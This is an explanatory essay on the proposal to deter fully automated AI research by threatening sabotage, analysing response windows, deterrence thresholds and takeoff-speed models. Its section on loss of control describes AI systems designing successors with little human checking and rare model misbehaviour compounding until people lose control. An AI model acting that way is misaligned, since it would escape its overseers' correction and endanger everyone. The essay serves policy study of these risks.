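# Takeoff speed and the deterrence of fully automated AI research

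## The proposal to deter fully automated AI research

Intelligence recursion is AI research that runs without human researchers. A population of AI systems designs, builds and tests the next generation, which then takes over the work. No developer has done this yet. The idea is old, and most people in the field know it as recursive self-improvement. Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means*, traces it to the British mathematician Irving John Good, who wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to stay under control. A recent proposal is that governments should treat the start of such a process roughly as they would treat a grave military provocation, and threaten to sabotage any rival that attempts it.

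The proposal comes from "Superintelligence Strategy", a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Schmidt once ran Google; and Wang then headed Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. By superintelligence they mean AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect that any great power would act to stop a rival from acquiring it alone. They call the resulting standoff, in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage those bids, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name plays on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would strike back.

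The threat needs a red line, a stated or understood threshold that triggers a response when crossed. Hendrycks and his co-authors' leading candidate is a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without human researchers.

### What counts as a recursion

The proposal defines an intelligence recursion as "fully autonomous AI research and development", as distinct from today's practice, in which AI only helps human researchers. This definition is much narrower than what most people mean by AI "automating" research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop held by a policy center at Georgetown University, uses "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that speeds up AI research. That includes a programmer accepting a suggested line of code, which falls far short of an intelligence recursion.

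An experiment from April 2026 came close to fully automated research, but it was still AI-assisted under the paper's definition because humans picked the problem and wrote the scoring rules, however little they did after the first day. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how agents running on Claude, the company's AI model, worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers took the performance gap between the weak supervisor alone and the strong model trained on correct answers, and measured how much of it each method recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours of work, though the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

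Anthropic has also tried to measure the distinction by grading its research work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organization, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One step below the top, the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. By August 2026 about 26% of the company's AI research was at that level, up from under 1% in February, and none was fully autonomous, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a summary in the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. Claude studied how the tasks were done and a separate instance of Claude assigned the grades, so the 26% figure could be somewhat too high or too low. The finding that no research was fully autonomous is harder to dispute, since Anthropic has little obvious reason to hide a milestone that it has published a scale to detect.

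### A decade in a year

The paper illustrates the danger with simple arithmetic. If a developer builds an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human and then makes 10,000 copies, each copy does 100 researcher-years of work in a calendar year, and together they do a million.

Nobody expects a million researcher-years to produce proportionate progress, because experiments need time on scarce chips, many copies would chase the same ideas, and good ideas get harder to find. The proposal therefore assumes a much smaller effect. Even if the whole field moved only ten times faster, a decade of AI progress would fit into a year. This makes a large allowance for those limits. For an illustrative developer with 1,000 human researchers, the new workforce would multiply research labor by a thousand. If progress then sped up only tenfold, each tenfold increase in labor would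 little more than double its pace.

The number of copies now looks like the easier of the two inputs to achieve. 杨's article *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, published on a Chinese financial news site, reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at the same time in August 2026, three times the paper's figure. But those agents worked under human direction, and they are not the tireless world-class researchers of the thought experiment. They still lack the quality of such researchers, above all in deciding what to work on. Anthropic names research taste and judgment as the area where humans keep an advantage, including knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach has hit a dead end.

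A single generation of AI researchers, never improved, would be enough to make the decade of progress in a year, so this arithmetic doesn't depend on recursive improvement. Improvement becomes recursive if the systems they build are better researchers than they are, so that the second decade of progress takes less than a year and the third even less. Whether that happens depends on how quickly research gets harder as it advances, which economists study with growth models. Takeoff speed is the usual name for how quickly AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability.

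### Why a rival would care

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that a state running fully automated AI research might gain a decisive advantage over its rivals or lose control of the AI it creates.

Winning here means gaining a lead so large that rivals, even nuclear-armed ones, can no longer resist the leader. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls this a strategic monopoly, and other writers call it a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja put less weight on any particular superweapon than on the general ability to invent and field new weapons faster than anyone else. A state with that ability might eventually undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM, doubt that one country could get so far ahead, and point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer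 that a recursion could turn a lead of months into a much larger one.

A tenfold speedup could turn a small lead into a large one. If one developer starts six months ahead of its rival and runs for a year at ten times the old pace, while the rival continues at the old pace, the leader finishes nine and a half years ahead, measured in progress at the old pace. This calculation leaves out a good deal, including the possibility that the rival steals the leader's models, copies its methods or starts a recursion of its own. Nine years of AI progress is also not the same as a military victory.

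Leaders of AI companies have voiced the idea too. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on how "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", and Sam Altman of OpenAI musing about doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month. Their argument does not depend on the two executives being right, because a defense ministry cannot plan on the assumption that the leading companies are wrong about their own technology. This is a fair description of how defense ministries reason, but it shows only that states may act on the fear of a fast recursion, not that one is likely.

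A recursion could also lead to loss of control. In a recursion, AI systems design their successors with wide freedom and little human checking, so a flaw in one generation can pass into the next. Anthropic concedes that the rare misbehavior of present models could compound in this way, becoming more frequent and less understood, until people lose control of the systems. This would endanger everyone, including the allies of the state responsible, whichever country was ahead. Two countries running recursions at the same pace would not have to fear a monopoly by the other, but each would still have reason to fear both countries' AI systems.

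So only the fear of monopoly depends directly on outrunning rivals. Speed also affects control, since people supervise a fast process less well than a slow one, but there it matters how fast the AI moves relative to human oversight, regardless of which country is ahead. A slow recursion might still be reckless even if nobody feared it as a bid for dominance.

### Sabotage before the fact

MAIM is partly a prediction that states will be tempted to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project, whether or not anyone writes a doctrine for it. It is also advice to manage that temptation through declared thresholds, graduated responses, ways to verify what others are doing and, as the AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions, datacenters built away from cities. Hendrycks and Khoja use this distinction to answer critics who call MAIM dangerous. They reply that much of the danger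 comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence can mislead because MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation. The threatened state acts while its rival's project is unfinished, whereas MAD deters an attacker with the prospect of a nuclear response. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They argue that some standard objections therefore do not apply. MAIM does not need weapons that can survive a first strike, because it does not involve responding to one. It also does not need the victim to know who did the damage, because a developer who expects sabotage from somebody already has reason to hesitate. The proposal's advocates have not always kept preemption and retaliation distinct. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion piece supporting the proposal,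 describes a threat of "preemptive sabotage" and then warns that destabilizing projects will "provoke retaliation".

The distinction matters here because sabotage works only if it happens before a rival secures a decisive advantage, whereas the threat of a retaliatory strike can deter an attack even if the strike would come a week later.

The paper arranges the possible responses as an escalation ladder. It starts with espionage to learn what a rival is doing, followed by covert sabotage to degrade the rival's project, open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on datacenters, which the paper describes as probably unnecessary. At the top are broader hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. The lower rungs also serve as warnings, because a state whose project suffers a small disruption learns that somebody has noticed, objects, and may go further.

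Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research institute RAND, and his colleagues object that a state loses its superintelligence project whether it gives the project up or a rival sabotages it, so it may as well press on. Deterrence theorists would call the lower rungs of MAIM deterrence by denial, because they threaten to make the project fail but not to inflict further harm, as deterrence by punishment would. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state determined to race would still pay heavily to harden its facilities, which would leave less money for research and reveal its intentions to everyone.

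That helps, but the objection still has some force. Let V be what a decisive advantage is worth to a state, C what the state would lose by trying for one, and p the chance that sabotage stops the attempt. Trying is worthwhile whenever (1 − p)V is greater than C. If V is a hundred times C, denial alone deters only when p is above 99%. Threats from the top of the escalation ladder raise C, so a lower p is enough to deter, but they risk a wider war. Without such threats, the scheme depends on sabotage that is almost certain to work, and therefore almost certain to arrive in time.

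### Why not draw the line at AGI?

"AGI", or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work, and many companies say they are building it. Hendrycks and Khoja reject this more familiar threshold as a red line and call it "vacuous". A rival threatened with sabotage upon AGI would learn almost nothing about what to avoid, because there is no agreed test for when a system qualifies, and two governments could disagree about the same model.

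Recursion is a better target for deterrence than general intelligence because a developer can decide not to start it, or stop once it has begun. A model's general intelligence is a matter of degree and may increase without its developers noticing. Recursion is also close to what rivals fear. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the clear case as a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state engineering the next generation of AI fully autonomously, which few would mistake for ordinary activity.

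The problem is research that falls just short of full automation. A laboratory that kept a few people to approve the machines' plans would not be running a recursion as defined, but it might move nearly as fast as one that was. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the change to AI. This is far short of a tenfold speedup, but it happened while people still directed the research.

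Hendrycks and Khoja think a red line can deter without being exact. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. Courts also apply inexact standards such as "reasonable". States could begin with a rough threshold and refine it through talks, and in the worst case an early act of sabotage would show where the line was. They make a persuasive case that deterrence can tolerate this much vagueness, but they assume that states will have time for those talks.

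David Abecassis, another critic, has argued that a recursion could finish in days to weeks, too fast for a red line to matter, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. A rival also might not know when it began. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews, at the company's invitation, and still found that much of the evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". A foreign intelligence service would have less information to start with. The proposal therefore depends on whether a rival can notice that a state has handed its AI research over to machines, decide how to respond and act effectively before the result is out of reach.

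## The timing condition for deterrence

Sabotage can prevent a decisive advantage only if it takes effect in time. The response window, W, runs from the moment a developer crosses the red line until sabotage can no longer prevent that advantage. The response lag, T, starts at the same moment and covers the time a rival needs to detect the crossing, decide what to do, act and have an effect. The timing condition is therefore W > T.

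Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe nearly the same condition using "breakout time", the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond permitted levels of AI. Other countries have to detect the advance and respond in less time than that.

### What fills the window and the lag

W has at least two stages. The first is the takeoff, which lasts until the AI systems far exceed human ability. In the second, the developer turns that ability into weapons or defenses that rivals cannot overcome. Building these takes time, so W could be much longer than the takeoff.

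It could also be shorter. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr argues that a side that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes could block the strike, giving it a "veto power" over the rival's threat. In that case the second stage adds nothing to W. The window may also close at different times for different kinds of sabotage. An AI that finds and fixes every flaw in a datacenter's software would end the threat of cyberattack, but a missile could still destroy the building.

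T is the sum of four delays: detection, decision, action and effect. The effect may come well after the action, since corrupted training data, for example, might take weeks to spoil a model. A rival can shorten T by preparing, for instance by planting malware years in advance. Developers can prepare too, so it would be prudent to estimate W on the assumption that they have planned the whole sequence to succeed with little risk of discovery. In nuclear safeguards, "conversion time" is the time needed to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. The definition, in a glossary on file at the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, includes the same assumption about the state.

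Governments have made this kind of comparison before, over Iran's uranium. Shortly before the 2015 nuclear deal, Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the International Atomic Energy Agency, estimated Iran's timeline in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. Producing the material for one bomb takes about 5,000 units of enrichment work. Iran had about 9,000 working centrifuges, each of which could do up to one unit a year, so it would have needed six to seven months, or three months if it started with the uranium it had already partly enriched.

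Heinonen compared these times with how long detection and action would take. If Iran did not try to hide its work, inspectors would notice within about two weeks, and the agency's board would need another week or two. If it did, laboratory samples would take at least two months, and a second round would take about another month. He estimated this would leave the world three or four months to act.

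Concealment would therefore use up a large part of the window. The partly enriched stock matters as well, because a developer that begins a recursion with stronger models likewise has less far to go. But the enrichment estimate only requires dividing 5,000 by 9,000. No comparable calculation is possible for AI, because nobody knows how much research lies between the first fully automated laboratory and a decisive advantage, or how much harder each step will be than the one before.

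### Stopping a recursion and deterring one

A rival for which W exceeds T can stop a recursion if its sabotage works. To deter one, it also needs the developer to expect to be stopped. Otherwise the developer goes ahead and the rival has to carry out its threat. A bluff can also deter, as long as the developer believes it. Nuclear inspectors rely on expectations in the same way. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the IAEA's aim of deterring the diversion of nuclear material "by the risk of early detection".

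How strong must the expectation be? The simpler test, (1 − p)V > C, charges the developer the same cost whether or not sabotage succeeds. To separate the two outcomes, let G be what the developer gains from a successful recursion and K what it loses if a rival sabotages the attempt. Let s be the probability, in the developer's own estimation, of sabotage that is both timely and effective. If holding back is worth zero, the expected value of going ahead is

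(1 − s)G − sK.

This is negative, and the threat deters a developer that weighs gains and losses evenly, when

s > G/(G + K).

If G is 100 and K is 20, s has to exceed 83%. If K is also 100, s has to exceed 50%. Nobody has measured G, K or s, so these numbers and those in the examples that follow are illustrative.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same threshold for a state deciding whether to cheat on an arms control treaty, with the probability of detection in place of s. A rival that detects a recursion still needs time to respond. *Timely inspection and deterrence* uses "critical time" for the longest interval within which inspectors must detect a violation for the agreement to achieve its purpose. Here the critical time is W minus the time the rival needs to respond. If W is six months and the rival needs two months to decide, act and have an effect,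 its spies have four months to detect the recursion.

The same algebra helps explain why nuclear deterrence can work despite so much more doubt. In a nuclear first strike, K is the devastation the attacker suffers if the other side's weapons survive and are fired back. If K is a hundred times G, a 1% chance that the strike fails is enough to deter it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this with a race to AGI, in which the loser has no credible second strike because the winner dominates it in every domain. That is a strong assumption, but MAIM's advocates fear something close to it. To the extent that they are right, they cannot count on punishing a developer afterwards.

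### A response that takes two months

Suppose that T is two months, that sabotage always works if it arrives in time, and that nobody knows W. An exponential distribution is a simple way to represent the uncertainty about W, because statisticians often use it for waiting times and it requires only an average. If the average window is m months, the chance that W exceeds T is e^(−T/m).

| Average window | Chance of a timely response, T = 2 months | Chance of a timely response, T = 4 months |
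|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 14% | 2% |
| 12 months | 85% | 72% |
| 60 months | 97% | 94% |

With an average window of one month and a two-month lag, the developer goes ahead unless it stands to lose more than six times what it could gain. With an average window of 12 months, the rival barely exceeds the 83% it needs when K is 20. If its response takes four months instead of two, it falls short.

A two-month response could fail 15% of the time even though the window averages twelve months, because the exponential distribution gives a lot of weight to short windows. If everyone knew that W was exactly twelve months, the response would always be in time. Uncertainty about takeoff speed therefore weakens the threat even when the average estimate of W is much longer than the response time.

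Sabotage also sometimes fails. If it works nine times in ten, an average window of 12 months gives an s of 76%, and reaching 83% would take an average window of 26 months. If it works eight times in ten, a single attempt can't reach 83% however long the window is, so the rival needs time for a second.

The two sides may also disagree about the window. Developers that expect the fastest takeoff are the hardest to deter, whether or not they are correct. For example, a developer that expects a window of about a month puts s at 14% and starts the recursion, while a rival that expects a year has good reason to think it can still stop the developer. If the rival is right, it will probably resort to sabotage, and escalation may follow, even though an accurate estimate might have persuaded the developer to hold back.

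### What a state loses by holding back

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) objects that halting a project is about as bad for the developer as losing it to sabotage. If so, K is close to zero. When K is zero, the threshold is 100%, and a threat that leaves the developer any chance of success fails to deter it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the cost of hardening facilities would slow a bid, and that threats can also influence which methods a state uses. If rivals tie their threats to especially risky methods, such as a recursion, the state has a reason to choose less risky ones.

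The point about methods is the stronger of the two, because it challenges the assumption that the alternative to a recursion is no AI program at all. A state could give up the recursion and keep its human-led research. Let A be the value of doing so, compared with halting altogether. The threat then deters a recursion when

s > (G − A)/(G + K).

If G is 100, K is 0 and A is 40, the threshold falls from 100% to 60%, which is still demanding but no longer requires sabotage to be certain.

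This depends on rivals leaving the human-led program alone. Avenhaus shows that false alarms make a treaty harder to enforce, because a state has less reason to comply if it may be punished anyway. Suppose G and K are both 100, and a state that holds back has a 25% chance of being attacked by mistake and losing 80. Holding back is then worth −20, and the threshold rises from 50% to 60%. Fear that a rival will start its own recursion also raises the threshold.

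Threats can also push a state toward secrecy. Delaney observes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that if the American government expected China to attack and expected to back down itself, its best strategy might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly. A hidden recursion takes longer to detect, which lengthens T and lowers s. So the same threat might produce a safer program or a better hidden one, depending largely on how likely the state thinks spies are to discover a hidden program.

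### Seven conditions for deterrence

The most systematic test of MAIM comes from David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI development. Drawing on the literature on military deterrence, Abecassis lists seven conditions:

1. A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
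2. Rivals can monitor the line.
3. Rivals can communicate the line clearly.
4. The deterring state is credibly able to carry out its threat.
5. It is credibly willing to do so.
6. The cost it threatens outweighs what the other state could gain.
7. The other state responds to costs and benefits.

Most of these conditions contain an assumption about time. A state must cross the line on its way to a decisive advantage, and it must do so early enough for rivals to respond. Monitoring that reveals a recursion after the window W has closed is useless for prevention. The ability to sabotage a project within a year doesn't help if the window is three months. The threatened loss also depends on timing, because it depends on s, which depends on whether the sabotage would arrive in time.

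A state must also be willing to act before the window closes, and each warning step on MAIM's escalation ladder uses up part of that window. If a state needs three weeks to try each of four measures and see whether it has worked, all four take twelve weeks. This caution is sensible in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one the state may have to skip the early steps or lose its chance to use the later ones.

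Clear communication is easier, since governments can announce a red line years before anyone can cross it. Responsiveness to costs and benefits depends mainly on a government's temperament. Abecassis notes that a cautious government might refrain from a recursion even if the expected gain were positive, which would lower the threshold. A frightened one might go ahead at worse odds.

His main complaint is that the line comes too late. He writes that reacting to the deployment of AI systems capable of recursion is "as late in the game as one could possibly react". Human researchers limit the pace of the work until that point, and once that limit is gone, rivals have only the remaining time to react. He thinks the gap between acceptable activity, such as AI that writes software on its own, and a decisive weapon is so short that the monitoring and speed required seem "practically unattainable".

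Taken literally, this is an exaggeration, because a rival could still intervene halfway through a recursion, and might have several opportunities if W is a year or more. But a line at the start of the recursion gives rivals less time than any earlier line would. If states drew it six months sooner, W would be six months longer, regardless of takeoff speed. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a recursion proves too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, inspections and other transparency measures could help states commit to earlier ones.

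Abecassis considers this part of the plan circular. States are supposed to obtain transparency by threatening sabotage, but they need transparency to know when to carry out the threat. Espionage might get the process started if it is good enough to make the first threats believable.

### Months, or days to weeks

The two camps appear to disagree widely about how long a recursion would take. In a social media post quoted by Abecassis, Hendrycks wrote that one "would likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage". The same claim appears in a reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, as an answer to their complaint that AI development has no clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja later widened the range to "months to years" and concluded that rivals would have plenty of time.

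Hendrycks and Khoja attribute the opposing figure of "days to weeks" to Abecassis, but his MIRI essay contains no estimate in days or weeks. He reports only that others find it plausible that a recursion could go too quickly for anyone to identify it and respond. He may have given the figure elsewhere, but the essay's argument doesn't depend on it, since he thinks a line at recursion is too late "either way".

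Even if Hendrycks is right that a recursion would take months, that doesn't settle whether the threat of sabotage would deter a developer. With a two-month lag and perfectly reliable sabotage, s is 51% if the window averages three months, which is barely enough to deter a developer that would lose as much as it could gain. If the window averages eleven months, s is 83%, about the level needed to deter a developer whose loss would be a fifth of its gain. Two people who both expect a recursion to take months could therefore disagree about whether the threat works. If the window averages three weeks, s is about 6%, and they would mostly agree that it doesn't.

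The estimates also measure the time to superintelligence, which can differ from W. Rivals have more time than that if the developer still has to build weapons, but not if Mazarr is right that a superintelligence could block their attacks immediately.

Delaney looks for a middle range of takeoff speeds, because a takeoff that is too fast may catch China unawares and one that is too slow may never give the United States a decisive advantage. He thinks a takeoff over months to years would probably leave China time to notice and respond. In the threshold formula, slow progress helps deterrence by lengthening W, which raises s, and by giving rivals time to catch up, which lowers G. If G falls from 100 to 20 while K stays at 20, the s needed to deter falls from 83% to 50%. A fast takeoff shortens W and raises G, so rivals need a more reliable threat but have less time to carry it out.

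## How fast AI research could speed itself up

How long rivals have to respond depends first on the speed of the software feedback loop, in which better AI improves the algorithms, data and code that go into the next AI, without any new chips. Every estimate of that speed comes from a model or from judgment. Most of the models use a version of one equation that economists wrote to describe research in general.

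### The feedback loop in one equation

Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work a developer gets out of a given stock of chips. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI workers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is the rate at which efficiency improves. On the right, L is the amount of research labor and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ describes how much extra labor helps. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast, but economists usually assume a lower value because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is above zero, each improvement makes the next one harder because researchers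 use up the easy ideas first.

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth in this model gradually slows, and Jones argued that technology has kept advancing because the population has kept growing. AI changes this because the research workforce grows whenever the software improves. If AI does all the work, L equals the amount of computing power C multiplied by A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

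Dividing by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as the software improves. If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant. If λ is smaller, growth slows even though AI is doing all the research. The usual measure is the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, which is roughly how many times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Growth accelerates when r is above 1.

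Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, so that r is 1.6. When efficiency doubles, so does the AI workforce, which by itself would raise efficiency's growth rate by 74%. But new ideas also become harder to find, which reduces that higher rate by 29%. Efficiency therefore grows 23% faster than before, and the next doubling takes 81% as long.

Ord also uses the letter r, but for the whole exponent 1+λ−β, which is 1.3 in this example. The other studies of automated AI research discussed here use r for the ratio, which is 1.6. The two versions of r are above 1 in exactly the same cases, so the difference is easy to miss, but it matters when r is used to calculate a speed.

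The equation describes a workforce that grows in number but not in intelligence, and Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". A real developer would use some of its gains to make the AI more intelligent, presumably because that would help more than adding workers. Ord therefore treats the equation as something of a lower bound on what could happen.

### Nine tenths of the time

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff showed that a loop like this leads to infinitely many doublings in a finite time. If the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, they all fit into four years. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, or asymptote. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this literally to happen. Something would stop the process first, such as a physical limit or the time each trip around the loop takes. The equation could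 still describe much of the rise before then.

The date of the asymptote follows from the growth rate. Call the growth rate g at the start and G at any later time. G is proportional to A^(λ−β), and A grows at the rate G, so G itself grows at the rate (λ−β)G. This gives dG/dt = (λ−β)G², and the solution is

G = g / (1 − (λ−β)gt).

Growth becomes infinite when the denominator reaches zero, at t = 1/((λ−β)g). Progress is ten times as fast as at the start when the denominator has fallen to one tenth, at t = 0.9/((λ−β)g), which is nine tenths of the time until growth becomes infinite. This is true for any values of λ, β and g, as long as λ is larger than β.

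For example, let λ−β be 0.3 and g be 2 a year. A g of 2 means that efficiency doubles about every four months, which is close to the recent pace. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model of given performance by roughly a factor of three each year, which corresponds to a g of 1.1. Anthropic informally estimates a further threefold gain from improvements made after the main training run, which would bring g to 2.2.

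| Pace compared with the start | Time gone | Time left | Efficiency compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 months | 10 months | 10 times |
| 5 times | 16 months | 4 months | 210 times |
| 10 times | 18 months | 2 months | 2,150 times |
| 100 times | 19.8 months | 6 days | 4.6 million times |

A rival that waits for unmistakable evidence of a recursion would lose most of the time it has to respond. In this example, a government that started responding once progress was ten times as fast would have two months to decide, carry out its sabotage and have an effect. Starting when the pace had only doubled would give it ten months, but a doubling is hard to detect from outside. Even METR's inside look at Anthropic was inconclusive.

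The time left at any moment is 1/((λ−β)G), so it depends on the current pace and not on how long the recursion has been running. Full automation might speed up research immediately. If replacing the human researchers made progress eight times as fast on the first day, the asymptote in the example would come after two and a half months instead of twenty. With or without that initial jump, two months would remain once progress reached ten times today's pace. A rival could work out its remaining time without knowing when the recursion began, but it would need to know λ−β, which nobody does.

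The calculation also assumes that the developer adds no chips, that λ and β stay the same, that software can improve without limit, and that each better AI starts work immediately, without waiting for training runs or experiments. More chips would make progress faster than the equation predicts, while delays or a limit on software improvement would make it slower. If software in the example could improve only a thousandfold, progress would never exceed eight times its starting pace.

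### Estimating r from past research

Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ or β separately. If efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, L^λ A^(−β) must have stayed constant, so λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Therefore r, which is λ/β, equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, March 2025) compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. Some of its evidence comes from image recognition, where OpenAI found that the computing power needed to run a system with the same results fell to one-eighteenth of its earlier level between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. Across several areas, Eth and Davidson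 concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown. That would put r, the ratio of the two growth rates, above 1, and they thought fully automated research could then produce dramatically more advanced AI within months on the same chips.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, repeated the exercise for Epoch AI in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (in which AI learns by trial and error), using published papers as the measure of effort. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting central estimates of r as between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models, the 90% interval is entirely above 1, from about 1.1 to 3.2. The other two intervals include values above and below 1, and the wider one runs from 0.4 to 2.7.

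The evidence leans toward acceleration, but I would not call it strong. Counting papers to measure research effort misses ideas borrowed from other areas. For instance, language models commonly use residual connections, which give information a shortcut between the layers of a network. Much of the inspiration for them came from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget. Their central figures have inputs growing at a rate of about 1.15 a year and efficiency at about 1.1, which puts r just below 1. Two reasonable measures of effort therefore put r on opposite sides of the threshold.

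The past may also be a poor guide because researchers had more computing power every year. Some improvements that look like better software work well only on large systems, so Chan and colleagues expect r to be lower when the supply of chips is fixed. Under one simple assumption about how much research depends on computing power, all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r fall below 1.

The value of r could be higher, too. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run. They also usually treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of less capable ones, even though a very large group of mediocre researchers might never match one brilliant researcher.

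Even if r were measured perfectly, applying the model to automated AI research would require a large extrapolation. Jones designed it for an economy where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, but AI research that speeds itself up could multiply research labor many times over within a few years. The model also sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes if there are enough researchers.

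### The same r can give different speeds

Whether progress accelerates depends on r, but the timing depends on λ−β and the starting pace, so two studies with similar estimates of r can still differ by years in their timelines.

Chan and colleagues, whose September 2026 paper has co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, average the three areas that Ho and Whitfill studied and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They assume that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, in line with recent progress. Each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, and it reaches an asymptote about two months later, at roughly 19 months.

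A λ of 1.40 looks too high, because duplicated work should normally keep λ at or below 1. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. If λ is 0.6 and r stays the same, a tenfold speedup takes about three years instead of a year and a half.

On the other hand, Chan and colleagues start from today's pace of research, which leaves out any immediate, and possibly large, gain from replacing people with a much larger AI workforce. They estimate that OpenAI's chips could produce about 10 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) a day. At half a million tokens for a day of research, that would equal the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than current systems. Their 17-month estimate could therefore be too long or too short.

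Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, includes both an immediate jump in speed and a ceiling on software. It defines full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labor by 900. The model draws its inputs at random from these ranges and runs many times:

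| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from adding parallel labor (like λ, but adjusted for fixed computing power) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The estimate of the initial speedup comes mostly from expert opinion. Five AI researchers' estimates of the software speedup averaged about tenfold when they were asked directly, and 28-fold when they were asked about each source of speedup separately. A simple economic calculation gave 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of eightfold to be cautious.

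Their median for r started at 1.4, based on Epoch's data on computer vision. They doubled it to 2.8 because training improvements also make AI more capable, and raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after training. They then lowered it to 3 because experiments would have no extra computing power, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever-larger systems to work with, and to 1.2 because ideas will probably be harder to find by the time full automation arrives. Each step is defensible, but each moved the estimate by about 0.5 or more, and the final median is only 0.2 above the threshold.

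In the simulations, there is about a 60% chance that more than three years' worth of total AI progress at recent rates happens in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth does. The chances of the same amounts in four months are about 40% and 10%. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to growth in computing power, so three years of total progress through software alone takes six years' worth of software progress. They don't expect 30 years of progress in one year without a major change in how people build AI.

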